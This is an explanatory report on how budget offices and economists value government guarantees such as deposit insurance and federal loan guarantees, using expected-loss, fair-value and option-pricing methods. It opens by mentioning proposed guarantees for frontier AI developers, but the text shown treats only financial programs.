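# What government insurance guarantees cost: fair-value and option-pricing estimates, and whether they can price a guarantee for frontier AI developers

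## Guarantees, expected losses and market prices

A government guarantee is a promise to cover a loss if a stated event occurs, such as a bank failing, a homeowner defaulting on a mortgage, or a company going bankrupt with an underfunded pension plan. Whether or not the government charges a fee, it takes on a contingent liability, an obligation that becomes payable only if the event happens. *Valuing and Accounting for Loan Guarantees* (Mody and Patro, 1996) lists purposes such as protecting bank depositors, promoting exports, bailing out distressed companies and, especially in developing countries, drawing private lenders into infrastructure.

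A government guarantee may cost nothing for decades and then a great deal at once, so its cost in any given year is hard to estimate. Economists and budget offices have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly for American programs. It has recently come up again in proposals for a federal guarantee against catastrophic losses caused by frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies have no history of catastrophic losses on which to base an estimate.

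The existing commitments are very large. At the end of 2021 federal credit and insurance programs covered $37.3 trillion, about a third of the financial assets of American households, according to CBO's *Financial Commitments of Federal Credit and Insurance Programs, 2012 to 2021*. (CBO is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates for Congress what programs and bills will cost.)

### Cash budgeting and accrual budgeting

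Most governments keep their budgets on a cash basis, recording money when it moves. In an example from Mody and Patro, a government that lends someone $100 records an outflow of $100, but if it instead guarantees a private bank's $100 loan to the same person, it records nothing unless the borrower defaults. Lucas and Phaup (2010) point out in *The Cost of Risk to the Government* that before 1990, new federal guarantees often had a negative recorded cost, because upfront fees arrived in the first year and defaults came a year or more later. Irwin argues in *Government Guarantees* that governments can therefore be tempted to grant too many.

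Accrual budgeting records the cost of a guarantee when the government makes it. Suppose an agency guarantees $100 million of loans, collects $1 million in fees immediately and expects to pay $3 million in claims in the fifth year. On a cash basis, the program earns $1 million in its first year and costs $3 million in its fifth, when the legislators who voted for it may no longer be in office. On an accrual basis, ignoring interest, it costs $2 million in the first year. Economists divide that cost by the amount guaranteed to get the subsidy rate, which here is 2 percent. To account for interest, the agency would convert the expected claims into a present value, the sum today that is equivalent to the future payments at a chosen discount rate.

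Congress moved federal loans and loan guarantees to this basis in the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 (FCRA), after deposit insurance had to absorb the savings and loan industry's losses. The act requires agencies to discount at the interest rates on Treasury securities. It exempts the agencies that provide deposit, pension, flood and crop insurance (2 U.S.C. §661e), so the budget still records the largest federal insurance commitments on a cash basis.

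In cash terms, deposit insurance reduces the projected federal deficit. The White House's *Housing Credit Programs* (2026) reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured an estimated $10.6 trillion of deposits as of September 2025 and held a fund of $150.1 billion, about 1.4 percent of that amount. It projects net outlays of minus $223.8 billion for deposit insurance over the ten years from 2027. That figure includes the repayment of $93.3 billion of earlier financing and a special charge on banks to recover losses from the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. It does not measure what the promise to depositors is worth. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, warned in 1997 that cash figures for federal insurance could be incomplete and misleading.

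Cash budgeting has survived for good reasons, though. CBO's *Cash and Accrual Measures in Federal Budgeting* credits it with being transparent and easy to verify, and it tracks what the government has to borrow. Accrual figures depend on long-range forecasts and change with their technical assumptions. Before extending accrual to a program, CBO would therefore ask whether the government's commitment is firm and whether anyone can project the cash flows accurately enough. The second condition is harder to meet for a guarantee against an event that has never happened.

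### Exposure, expected loss and price

People arguing about the cost of a guarantee often mean different quantities. The maximum exposure is what the government would pay if everything the guarantee covers went wrong. The expected loss is the average payout over all outcomes, each weighted by its real probability. The fair value, or market price, is what a private party would charge in a competitive market to take over the obligation.

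The first two can differ greatly. Of the $37.3 trillion covered in 2021, CBO counted $24.5 trillion as net exposure after adjusting for caps on coverage, losses already recognized and money set aside. The agencies had recognized losses of about $0.5 trillion, equal to about 2 percent of net exposure.

Expected loss is an average over possible outcomes, so it can differ a great deal from the payout in the most likely outcome. When CBO estimated the cost of federal terrorism insurance, it said there was no reliable way to predict the damage in any given year. It used a weighted average of outcomes, from zero damage to very large damage, with weights from industry experts. The expected loss is positive even though the most likely payout in any one year may well be zero. CBO calls programs that pay out only past some trigger "one-sided bets." CBO's *Explaining Analytical Methods* says the agency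 estimates their cost by considering a range of outcomes and their probabilities instead of a single forecast.

The difference between expected loss and price is less intuitive. *Financial Valuation of PBGC Insurance with Market-Implied Default Probabilities* (van Binsbergen, Novy-Marx and Rauh, 2014) explains it with a simple example. A stock market is at $100 and in a year will be at either $126 or $86, with equal probability. The riskless interest rate is zero. A put option on the market gives its holder the right to sell the market at a fixed price, called the strike. With a strike of $100, the put guarantees the market's current value, paying nothing if the market rises and $14 if it falls.

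The maximum exposure is $14 and the expected loss is half of that, $7, but the put's market price must be $9.10. If the put sold for $7, an investor could borrow $44.10, put $35 into the market, buy the put and keep the remaining $2.10 in cash. If the market rose by 26 percent, the $35 would become $44.10, enough to repay the loan. If the market fell by 14 percent, the $35 would shrink to $30.10, and the $14 from the put would cover the rest of the loan. Either way, the investor would make $2.10 without taking any risk or using any money of their own. Traders call this an arbitrage, and they would keep buying the put until its price reached $9.10.

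There is a shorter way to the same number. Ask what probability of a fall would make the market fairly priced at $100 for an investor who did not mind risk at all. Writing q for that probability,

126 × (1 − q) + 86 × q = 100, so q = 26/40 = 0.65.

The put is then worth 0.65 × $14 = $9.10. Economists call 0.65 the risk-neutral probability of the fall. More generally, if the market returns u in the good state and d in the bad one, and the riskless rate is r, the risk-neutral probability of the bad state is (u − r)/(u − d). The option's price is its average payoff under the risk-neutral probabilities, divided by 1 + r.

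The 0.65 is derived from the $100 market price and is not a forecast. The calculation doesn't use the real chance of a fall, which is still one half. An analyst who believed the chance was only 0.4 would put the expected loss at $5.60, but the put would still cost $9.10 as long as the market price stayed at $100. That price already reflects investors' views about probability and their dislike of losses.

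### Why a payout in bad times costs more than its average

The extra $2.10 is a risk premium, the compensation that investors require beyond the expected loss. Investors require it because the put pays out when the market is down. CBO's *Measuring the Cost of Government Activities That Involve Financial Risk* explains that people feel a loss in a weak economy, when incomes are low and money is scarce, more keenly than they enjoy an equal gain in a strong economy. A claim that pays out in a weak economy is therefore worth more than its average payout, and whoever sells it will want more than that average in return.

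The gap between the contract's price and its expected payout comes entirely from when it pays. A contract that paid $14 when the market rose would have the same expected payout of $7, but its price would be 0.35 × $14 = $4.90. A contract that paid $14 on a coin toss, unconnected with the market, would be worth about $7, because an investor could hold many such contracts and let the wins and losses average out. Investors demand a premium only for the part of a risk that moves with the whole economy, which economists call market risk, because holding many contracts doesn't average it out. Lucas and Phaup therefore think market risk is unlikely to be a major cost of flood or crop insurance but is a large cost of deposit and pension insurance. They cite work by Michael Falkenheim and George Pennacchi on a large sample of private American banks, which put the average real probability of insolvency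 within ten years at 4.5 percent and the risk-neutral probability at 11.19 percent. Those two figures aren't enough to calculate the cost of the guarantee, since they ignore when the failures occur, but the gap between them is proportionally much wider than the one between 0.5 and 0.65.

A government can borrow at the riskless rate because taxpayers, not its lenders, bear all the risk of its investments, so taking on risk still has a cost. Lucas and Phaup give the example of a government that borrows $100 at 5 percent and buys shares that will return either 20 percent or minus 2 percent. In a boom, it comes out $15 ahead. In a recession, it is $7 short and has to cover the gap through higher taxes, lower spending or more debt.

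The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind raised a more serious objection in 1970. They argued that the cost of bearing a risk goes to zero when a government spreads it over enough taxpayers. Their proof assumes, as they acknowledged, that the gains and losses are independent of the rest of national income. That assumption is reasonable for some public projects but poor for bank guarantees, because banks tend to fail together and in recessions. Their objection is therefore a strong argument against adding a risk premium to every guarantee, but a much weaker one against adding it to guarantees whose claims arrive in a recession. Whether the official budget should include the premium is a separate dispute, which has run longest over federal loans.

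### Three families of method

An expected-loss model estimates how often the event will happen and how much the government will then pay, averages over the outcomes and discounts the result at Treasury rates. FCRA estimates work this way, as does the simulation model of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal insurer of private pensions. In the two-state market, the method gives $7. Its strength is that analysts can later compare actual cash flows with the projections and correct their assumptions, as Falkenheim (2021) notes in *Fair-Value Budgeting*. But the method produces an average payout, which van Binsbergen and colleagues insist is not a valuation.

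A risky loan plus a full guarantee equals a riskless loan, so market-based discounting values the guarantee as the difference in value between the two loans. Mody and Patro reproduce a calculation by the economist Robert Merton from May 1990. A four-year bond of the truck maker Navistar traded at $89. Its promised payments, discounted at 9 percent, roughly the Treasury rate, were worth $100. A full guarantee was therefore worth $11.

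Few government programs have a traded equivalent like that, so CBO looks for private loans of similar maturity and default risk. It takes their interest rate, subtracts the parts that cover expected defaults and compensate investors for holding something hard to sell, and treats the rest as the price of market risk. For some programs, it instead scales up projected default losses by a factor drawn from market data. (In the two-state market, a factor of 1.3 would turn $7 into $9.10.) Including market risk can change an estimate greatly. In CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027*, the same projected cash flows yield a saving of $15.3 billion at Treasury rates and a cost of $51.9 billion at fair value.

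More market risk raises the discount rate on a loan and lowers the loan's value, but it pushes the discount rate on a guarantee's payouts below the riskless rate and raises their value. In the two-state market, a buyer who pays $9.10 for an average payoff of $7 loses 23 percent on average. An analyst who "adjusts for risk" by discounting future claims at a higher rate will therefore lower the guarantee's estimated cost when the adjustment should raise it. Fair-value estimates are also hard to check. Falkenheim observes that nobody sees the private equivalent of a federal loan, and he suggests that agencies could learn something by selling some loans or buying reinsurance on their guarantees.

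Option pricing values the guarantee as a put option. Let V be the value of a borrower's assets and F the debt that falls due. If V exceeds F, the lender gets F and the guarantor pays nothing. If V is below F, the guarantor pays F − V, the same as a put on the borrower's assets with a strike of F. The analyst models how V might move, using risk-neutral probabilities, and averages the payouts. The Black-Scholes formula, the best-known version, replaces the two states with continuous movement. The method suits banks and listed companies because analysts can infer something about V from their share prices. Lucas and Phaup note that analysts rarely use it for loans to individuals, because no one can observe the value of the underlying asset or say exactly what triggers default.

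### Four inputs

All these methods need the probability of the event and its severity, which is the amount the government pays if it happens. Mortgages have a long record of defaults from which to estimate both. For terrorism, CBO had to ask experts. Option pricing calculates the two together from the present value of the assets and their volatility, which is the standard deviation of their yearly returns.

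The third input is correlation, the tendency of losses to arrive together. It matters a good deal for federal guarantees because, as CBO notes, the government tends to step in where risks are very large or highly correlated. If 100 companies each have a 1 percent chance every year of causing a $1 billion loss, the expected total loss is $1 billion a year whether or not the losses are correlated. If the companies are independent, the yearly total will exceed $5 billion less than once in a thousand years. If one common shock strikes all of them or none, the total is zero in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. Suppose the government covers only the part of the yearly total above $20 billion. With independent companies, its expected loss is almost zero. With a common shock, each company is no more dangerous than before, but the government's expected loss is 1 percent of $80 billion,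 or $800 million a year.

The last input is the price of risk, the markup that turns 0.5 into 0.65. An expected-loss model sets it to zero. The other methods take it from the prices of traded assets, which works to the extent that some traded asset moves with the losses. If no asset does, the analyst has to choose a stand-in and can't use later payouts to check whether the choice was right.

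## Deposit insurance priced as a put option

When an insured bank fails, the FDIC pays the insured depositors and takes over the bank's assets. It loses the amount by which the deposits exceed the assets' value. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed that this makes deposit insurance a put option on the bank's assets, with the insured deposits as the strike price. The option expires when the insurer next examines the bank.

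### The formula

Merton valued this option with the Black-Scholes formula. If deposits earn the riskless interest rate, the guarantee costs

D·N(−d2) − V·N(−d1),

where d1 = [ln(V/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and d2 = d1 − σ√T.

V is the market value of the bank's assets today, D is its insured deposits today, T is the number of years until the next examination, and σ is the volatility of the assets. ln is the natural logarithm, and N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x. No interest rate appears because the deposits grow at the same rate the analyst uses to discount them.

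N(−d2) is the risk-neutral probability that the bank will be insolvent at the examination. The first term is therefore today's value of paying off depositors in the cases where the bank fails, and the second is today's value of the assets the insurer receives in those cases.

Take a bank with assets of 100, deposits of 90 and an examination in one year. With a volatility of 10 percent, d1 is 1.104 and d2 is 1.004, so the cost is

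90 × 0.1578 − 100 × 0.1349 = 0.71.

With a volatility of 20 percent, d1 falls to 0.627 and d2 to 0.427, and the cost is

90 × 0.3348 − 100 × 0.2654 = 3.59.

Doubling the volatility multiplies the cost by five. The risk-neutral probability of failure about doubles, from 16 to 33 percent, and the average shortfall in a failure rises from about 4.5 to 10.7. The shareholders' capital of 10 absorbs the first losses, like the deductible on an insurance policy, and when asset values swing more widely, losses exceed it more often and by more.

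### Working back from the share price

The formula needs the market value and volatility of the bank's assets, and nobody can observe either of them, because most bank loans never trade. Shares do trade, though. Shareholders receive V − D if the bank is solvent and nothing otherwise, which is the payoff of a call option, the right to buy an asset at a fixed price. If E is the market value of the shares and σE is their volatility, then

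E = V·N(d1) − D·N(d2) and σE = σ·N(d1)·V/E.

An analyst knows E, σE and D, and can solve the two equations for the two unknowns, V and σ. Two papers used this method to price the insurance of American banks from stock market data: *The valuation of FDIC deposit insurance using option-pricing estimates* (Marcus and Shaked, 1984) and *Pricing Risk-Adjusted Deposit Insurance* (Ronn and Verma, 1986).

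In the example with 10 percent asset volatility, the shares would be worth 10.71 and have a volatility of 81 percent. The bank's own capital is only 10. The other 0.71 is the value of the guarantee, which goes to the shareholders if the bank gets it free. Ritchken, Thomson and Popova (1995), in *The Changing Role of Banks and the Changing Value of Deposit Guarantees*, treat it as capital contributed by the government. The same bank with other asset volatilities gives these results:

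| Asset volatility | Share volatility | Risk-neutral probability of failure | Cost per $100 of deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 25% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 5.8% | 56% | 3.7% | $0.08 |
| 10% | 81% | 15.8% | $0.79 |
| 20% | 108% | 33.5% | $3.99 |

David Pyle wrote in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Economic Review* in 1984 that ordinary shares have an average volatility of 20 to 30 percent a year. If a bank has 10 percent capital and its shares are no more volatile than that, insuring it costs practically nothing under the model. This is why most published estimates are so low.

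Some analysts use a shortcut to estimate the value of a bank's assets (V) and their volatility (σ). Ruud (2007), in *The Fair Value of the Federal Deposit Insurance Guarantee*, adds the market value of the bank's shares (E) to the book value of its liabilities to get V, then multiplies the share volatility by E/V to get σ. Ruud notes that the second step is reasonable only when a bank is far from insolvency. In the example with 10 percent volatility, the shortcut gives a volatility of 8.6 percent and a cost of 0.36, about half the correct figure. The error is largest for weak banks, which account for most of the insurer's expected losses.

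When a firm has no traded shares, an analyst must infer the volatility of its assets from some other price. Acker and Jacewitz, in the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *Economic Review*, applied Merton's formula to four issuers of stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. They inferred asset volatility from the tokens' market prices and took capital from the issuers' published figures. The issuers' capital averaged about 0.9 percent of assets, compared with about 9.5 percent at banks. The estimated annual cost of a guarantee averaged about $3.20 per $100, at a time when the FDIC was charging banks between 2.5 and 42 cents.

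### Estimates beside the flat premium

Until 1989 the FDIC charged every bank the same rate, one-twelfth of 1 percent of its deposits a year, or 8.33 cents per $100. According to the FDIC, rebates reduced the effective rate to less than half of that in all but one year between 1950 and 1980. The full rate would have been a fair price for the bank in the table if its asset volatility had been about 5.8 percent, which is within the range of 5 to 6 percent that Pyle gives for long-term Treasury bonds.

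Ronn and Verma were more interested in how premiums should differ between banks than in their absolute level. *Risk Adjusted Deposit Insurance for Japanese Banks* (Sato, Ramachandran and Kang, 1990) reproduces some of Ronn and Verma's results, scaled so that the Bank of New York's fair premium is 1. The banks all paid the same rate, but the fair premium was 43.2 for Continental Illinois (which the FDIC had rescued in 1984), 40.8 for Wells Fargo, 9.8 for Citicorp and 0.02 for J.P. Morgan.

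Whalen (1997), in *The Competitive Implications of Safety Net-Related Subsidies*, surveyed this literature, including the work of Marcus and Shaked, for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. Most studies found that deposit insurance was worth a lot to a few weak banks and less than the actual premium to most of the others. Kuester and O'Brien studied 230 large banks and estimated that the average fair premium was about 0.4 cents per $100 in December 1986 and 2.3 cents a year later, while the FDIC charged 8.3 cents. The median fair premium in December 1987 was 0.07 cents.

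Whalen concludes that most banks received little or no subsidy, particularly after subtracting their regulatory costs. But he also finds that the estimates were unstable. In Kuester and O'Brien's sample, the correlation between the estimates for each bank at the end of 1986 and a year later was only 0.32, partly because the stock market crashed in October 1987 and share volatility rose.

Economists have also criticised how the formula models bank assets. Ritchken and colleagues observe that a loan can never repay more than its principal and interest, so a model in which assets can rise without limit may exaggerate the gains from taking risk and overvalue the guarantee. McCulloch (1978), however, argued in *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries* that the bell curve understates how often asset values fall suddenly and sharply, and so greatly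 undervalues the guarantee.

Neither criticism explains how the average fair premium could be so far below the actual one in the 1980s, when the insurance funds were suffering record losses. A better explanation is that Kuester and O'Brien assumed regulators close a bank when its assets fall to about the value of its liabilities. In practice, regulators often waited much longer.

### Forbearance

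Leaving an insolvent or nearly insolvent bank open is called forbearance. It raises the cost of insurance by increasing T, which always appears with σ in the formula as σ√T. A bank with 10 percent volatility that the insurer leaves alone for four years costs 3.59 to insure, the same as a bank with 20 percent volatility that the insurer examines after one year. If the insurer examined the first bank after one year, the cost would be 0.71.

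A bank regulator can end the deposit insurance put early by closing the bank, whereas an ordinary put lasts until a fixed date and its holder decides whether to exercise it. Ruud argues that if the insurer could observe the bank's assets accurately and continuously, it could close the bank at the moment of insolvency, and the guarantee would cost almost nothing unless the assets suddenly lost much of their value. The cost therefore depends on how often the insurer checks the bank's assets and how soon it acts.

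Pyle compared how much prompt closure and asset risk affect the insurer's liability. He modelled the guarantee as lasting forever, with random examinations about once a year, and varied the ratio of assets to deposits at which regulators close a bank. A 1 percent fall in that ratio raised the liability 7.4 to 19.8 times as much as a 1 percent rise in asset volatility. The gap was smaller for changes of about 20 percent, but the closure ratio still mattered more in every case. Closing a bank late postpones the insurer's loss, which lowers its present value, but in Pyle's model the loss grows by more than enough to offset this.

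Regulators can also close banks late without intending to. In Pyle's example, regulators must close a bank when the book value of its assets falls below 103 percent of its deposits. If book value overstates market value by 15 percent, the bank stays open until its assets are worth 87.5 percent of its deposits.

Ronn and Verma accounted for forbearance by assuming that the FDIC would put money into a troubled bank and close it only when its assets fell below 97 percent of its debts. If investors expect this help, part of the bank's share price reflects it, so the same price implies less valuable assets and a more expensive guarantee. Ronn and Verma also treated all of a bank's debt as effectively insured, because the FDIC usually protected every creditor of a failing bank.

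The estimated premium can depend mostly on the closure threshold. Whalen priced insurance for the 50 largest American bank holding companies in June 1996 and got an average of 1 cent per $100 at a threshold of 95 percent and 30 cents at 90 percent. The median at 90 percent was only 4 cents, so a few companies accounted for most of the increase in the average. When Sato and colleagues lowered the threshold from 97 to 94 percent for Japan's large city banks, the estimated premium rose nearly 600-fold for Saitama Bank and sixfold for Hokkaido Takushoku. Hokkaido Takushoku, which collapsed in 1997, had the highest premium at both thresholds, however.

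Forbearance is expensive, and an estimate that assumes prompt closure leaves out its cost. It can still be a reasonable policy, since closing many banks during a crisis may do more damage than waiting.

### Premiums that omit market risk

Merton's formula uses risk-neutral probabilities, so its result includes a premium for market risk. An insurer that sets its charges by averaging past losses omits this premium. The economist George Pennacchi argues that such an insurer subsidises banks even if its income covers its losses in the long run, because banks fail mostly when the economy is weak.

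The subsidy also affects which loans banks make. Suppose two banks each have an expected insured loss of 10 cents per $100 of deposits. One lends to property developers, who default in recessions, and the other to borrowers whose defaults have little to do with the economy. Private investors would demand a higher return for funding the first bank. If the insurer charges both 10 cents, the first bank can earn the higher interest rate on property loans without paying more for its deposits. A bank's best strategy is then to hold assets that do badly when everyone else's do, which cost the government the most to insure.

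The market price of deposit insurance rises in a recession, when banks can least afford it, which is a practical objection to charging the full price. The FDIC's *A Study of the Desirability and Feasibility of a Risk-Based Deposit Insurance* (1990) supported premiums that vary with risk but warned that higher charges for troubled banks could cause some of the losses they were meant to prevent. This is a reason to smooth premiums over time, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the guarantee.

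### An estimate from CBO

In a CBO working paper, which is not an official CBO estimate, Ruud modeled forbearance and market risk together. Her sample was 231 listed banks and bank holding companies that held about 30 percent of the assets of all insured institutions. She simulated the value of each one's assets and liabilities over five years, starting from its condition in December 2004.

Regulators in the model check each bank once a year and close it when its liabilities exceed its assets by at least 9 percent, a threshold Ruud took from the losses on large failed banks in the early 1990s. Banks that run short of capital stop paying dividends and "gamble for resurrection", taking larger risks because their shareholders have little left to lose. Ruud assumed this raises their asset volatility by 60 percent. She had no direct evidence for this figure and chose it to make the average five-year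 probability of failure, 2.06 percent, match the default record of companies with similar credit ratings.

The model projects that the FDIC would pay out $875 million for these banks over the five years, with less than $2 million in the first year and more than $400 million in the fifth. The fair value of the guarantee is about $1.2 billion, so premiums equal to the expected payouts would cover less than three-quarters of that value, which illustrates Pennacchi's point. The fair value drops to $451 million without the gambling assumption and rises to $1.7 billion if volatility doubles in weak banks.

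Scaled up to all insured institutions, the guarantee was worth about $4 billion over five years. The FDIC had been collecting premiums of only about $100 million a year.

Even the $4 billion estimate depended on calm markets. Ruud estimated each bank's volatility from the previous 260 days of share prices and set overall stock market volatility at 11 percent, its recent level, although the long-run figure in her source was 18 percent. The five years she was modelling included the 2008 financial crisis. Because the method uses recent prices, it tends to make a guarantee look cheapest after a long quiet period, when banks may have been building up risks that later cause failures.

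### The savings and loan crisis and the 2023 failures

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used short-term deposits to fund long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, thrifts had to pay more for deposits while their old mortgages lost value. The economist Edward Kane estimated that insured thrifts and mutual savings banks had a combined net worth between minus $100 billion and minus $175 billion in December 1981. Their accounts didn't show this because they recorded mortgages at book value. Pyle writes that this accounting allowed many insolvent institutions to stay open, and that regulators then hesitated to enforce a stricter rule because so many would have failed at once.

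Interest rates fell after 1981 and repaired part of the damage, but many thrifts with little or no capital then made riskier investments. Their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, became insolvent, and Congress abolished it in 1989. By the end of 1999 the crisis had cost about $153 billion. The thrift industry paid about $29 billion through insurance premiums and other charges, and taxpayers paid the remaining $124 billion.

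An analyst using market values would have seen a very large liability in 1981, years before the government paid out most of the cash. But the option method would have been hard to apply to individual thrifts, because many were owned by their depositors and had no shares. The FDIC's 1990 study likewise found that the method needed considerably more information than was available for most banks.

McCulloch wrote in 1978 that losses from loan defaults or embezzlement may roughly average out across banks each year, but a rise in interest rates hits all banks together, perhaps once in 10 or 100 years. He concluded that the insurer should keep its premiums in the years without failures. Because these shared losses are so rare, it is also hard to tell whether the premiums are high enough. According to the FDIC's study, a car insurer finds out fairly quickly because accidents are independent and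 spread evenly over time.

Interest rates rose steeply again in 2022, and Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds. It failed in March 2023, followed within days by Signature Bank and in May by First Republic. That May the FDIC estimated that the first two failures would cost its fund about $18.5 billion and First Republic's about $13 billion. This time the banking industry bore the cost. For the first two failures, the FDIC imposed a special charge based on each bank's uninsured deposits above $5 billion, so larger banks paid nearly all of it. The fund, which is financed by ordinary premiums, covered the cost of First Republic.

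Silicon Valley Bank's share price gave little warning that the bank was about to fail. Two days before regulators closed it, the stock market valued it at more than $15 billion, and an analyst who inferred the value of its assets from that price would have concluded that it was solvent. The next day, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. Merton's formula cannot account for such a run because it treats deposits as staying in the bank until the examination.

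The strike price also changed when the government decided, over the weekend after the first failure, to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. Most deposits at the two banks were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so a model that used insured deposits as the strike would have left most of the deposits out. The FDIC later attributed $16.3 billion of its losses to the decision to protect all depositors.

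## Federal loans and loan guarantees: two ways of scoring the cost

The federal budget records deposit insurance only as cash comes in and goes out. For loans and loan guarantees, the law requires an advance estimate of the cost, called a score. CBO scores each year's new loans in two ways, by the method in the Federal Credit Reform Act (FCRA) and at fair value. Both scores use the same forecasts of repayments and defaults, so the difference between them comes entirely from the price of risk.

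### The method in the Federal Credit Reform Act

FCRA defines the cost of a loan or guarantee as its long-term cost to the government in present value, excluding administrative expenses. The responsible agency projects every payment over the life of the loan, including the money lent, interest, principal, fees, default claims and recoveries after default. Each projected payment is an average over possible outcomes, so the projections include expected defaults. The agency discounts each payment at the average rate on Treasury securities of similar maturity, a rule that the Senate Budget Committee quotes.

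The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* (2025) gives an example in which the government lends $100 million for three years at 3 percent interest. It expects to lose $1 million a year to defaults, so it expects to receive $35 million, $34 million and $34 million. Discounted at Treasury rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 percent for the three years, those payments are worth $101.6 million today. That is $1.6 million more than the government lent, so under FCRA the loan counts as a saving of $1.6 million, a subsidy rate of minus 1.6 percent.

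The subsidy rate also affects how much an agency can lend. At a rate of 2 percent, it needs $2 million from Congress for every $100 million of loans. If the rate is negative, it needs no appropriation, and Falkenheim points out that appropriations then don't limit its lending, although the program's statute may. If defaults are later worse than projected, the money to cover them becomes available automatically. An agency that wants to lend more therefore benefits from a low estimate. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews the agencies' figures.

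### Adding a charge for market risk

The fair-value score of the same loan uses the same payments of $35 million, $34 million and $34 million. In the Congressional Research Service's example, the analyst adds 1.5 percentage points to each Treasury rate to compensate for market risk. This lowers the value of the payments to $98.7 million and turns the $1.6 million saving into a $1.3 million cost.

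CBO uses this technique, the adjusted discount rate, for housing and real estate loans. For mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), it calculates the addition to the discount rate from the premiums that private mortgage insurers charge. It raises those premiums because private policies cover only part of a loss and the FHA covers the whole mortgage, then subtracts the parts that pay for administration and expected defaults. According to *How CBO Estimates the Market Risk of Federal Credit Programs* (Falkenheim and Kiska 2022), the addition for 2022 was 0.9 percentage points a year for FHA mortgages and 0.37 points for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies under federal control.

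For student, commercial and consumer loans, CBO keeps the Treasury discount rate and multiplies the projected default losses, net of recoveries, by a number called a loss multiple. It considers this method more accurate for loans that run longer than the private loans it has data on.

CBO derives the multiples for business loans from the yields on corporate bonds. It averages over many years, so a financial crisis raises the estimated cost of new federal loans only slightly. These were the results for 2022:

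| Credit rating | Market risk premium, percentage points a year | Loss multiple |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.39 | 11.6 |
| A | 0.72 | 8.6 |
| BBB | 1.13 | 5.4 |
| BB | 1.48 | 2.4 |
| B | 1.65 | 2.2 |
| Below B- | 1.92 | 2.0 |

The premium rises as borrowers get riskier, but the multiple falls. A likely reason is that the safest companies hardly ever default except in a severe slump, when investors mind losses most. The price of a guarantee against an unlikely loss can therefore be many times the expected loss if the loss would tend to come in a weak economy.

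CBO appears to multiply a loan's whole expected loss by the multiple, so a multiple of 1 means no market risk. It describes the multiple as the ratio of a loan's risk premium to its loss rate, but multiplying losses by that ratio would add nothing to the cost when the premium equals the expected loss. Between its 2026 and 2027 reports, CBO's subsidy rate for the Department of Energy's Section 1703 loans for innovative technologies dropped by 10.7 percentage points under FCRA and 22.4 points at fair value, mainly because projected default losses fell. The second drop is 2.1 times the first, about what one would expect if CBO scales up the whole expected loss by the multiples of 2.0 to 2.2 that it uses for weak companies. If so, any error in the default forecast roughly doubles in the fair-value estimate for such borrowers.

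### One guarantee scored both ways

Suppose an agency fully guarantees $100 million of three-year business loans in return for an upfront fee of $4 million. It expects to pay $1 million in claims, net of recoveries, at the end of each year. The Treasury rate is 3 percent for every maturity and the loss multiple is 2.2. In millions of dollars, the expected claims are worth

1/1.03 + 1/1.03² + 1/1.03³ = 2.83.

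The FCRA cost is 2.83 − 4 = −1.17, a saving of $1.17 million. The fair-value cost is

2.2 × 2.83 − 4 = 2.22,

so the same guarantee now costs $2.22 million. Any multiple above about 1.4 would turn the saving into a cost.

The adjusted discount rate gives nearly the same answer. With losses of 1 percent a year, a multiple of 2.2 means investors want another 1.2 percent a year for market risk. If the loans pay 3 percent interest and carry the guarantee, they are worth $100 million. Without the guarantee, a lender expects $1 million less each year and discounts at 4.2 percent instead of 3, which makes the loans worth $93.9 million. The guarantee is worth the difference, $6.1 million, compared with $6.2 million using the multiple.

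The analyst has to compare the two loans because discounting the claims directly would raise their value from $2.83 million to $6.22 million only at a discount rate of about minus 29 percent a year.

### CBO's estimates for 2027

In August 2026 CBO estimated the lifetime cost of the $1.9 trillion of loans and guarantees that it expects the government to issue in 2027. About $1.7 trillion of that is guarantees. The saving of $15.3 billion under FCRA and the cost of $51.9 billion at fair value are $67.2 billion apart. The table shows where the gap comes from, with costs in billions of dollars and savings as negative numbers:

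| Type of loan | New credit | FCRA cost | Fair-value cost | Gap | Range of fair-value cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing and real estate | $1.6 trillion | −19.2 | 19.2 | 38.4 | 15.6 to 22.8 |
| Commercial | $226 billion | 0.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 15.4 to 22.5 |
| Student | $80 billion | 3.6 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 10.0 to 17.5 |

Consumer loans, at $7 million in total, are too small to matter.

Housing accounts for more than half of the gap because the government guarantees so many mortgages. The average subsidy rate on housing loans rises only from minus 1.2 percent to plus 1.2 percent. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac go from a saving of $12.5 billion to a cost of $3.9 billion, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which includes the FHA, goes from a saving of $8.7 billion to a cost of $8.1 billion. Market risk makes a much larger difference per dollar for commercial loans, where the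 average rate rises from 0.1 to 8.4 percent, and for student loans, where it rises from 4.6 to 17.2 percent. The widest gap in any program, 20.8 percentage points, is for guarantees to companies that make long-term investments in small businesses.

Of the 94 programs that CBO examined, 55 break even or save money under FCRA, but 30 of those have a cost at fair value. For loans issued in 2025, CBO had estimated a cost of $2.4 billion under FCRA and $65.2 billion at fair value. For loans issued in 2026, its January 2026 estimates were a saving of $12.5 billion under FCRA and a cost of $52.6 billion at fair value. The FCRA estimate changed from a cost to a saving, while the gap between the two estimates, which is the charge for market risk, stayed between about $63 billion and $67 billion in all three years.

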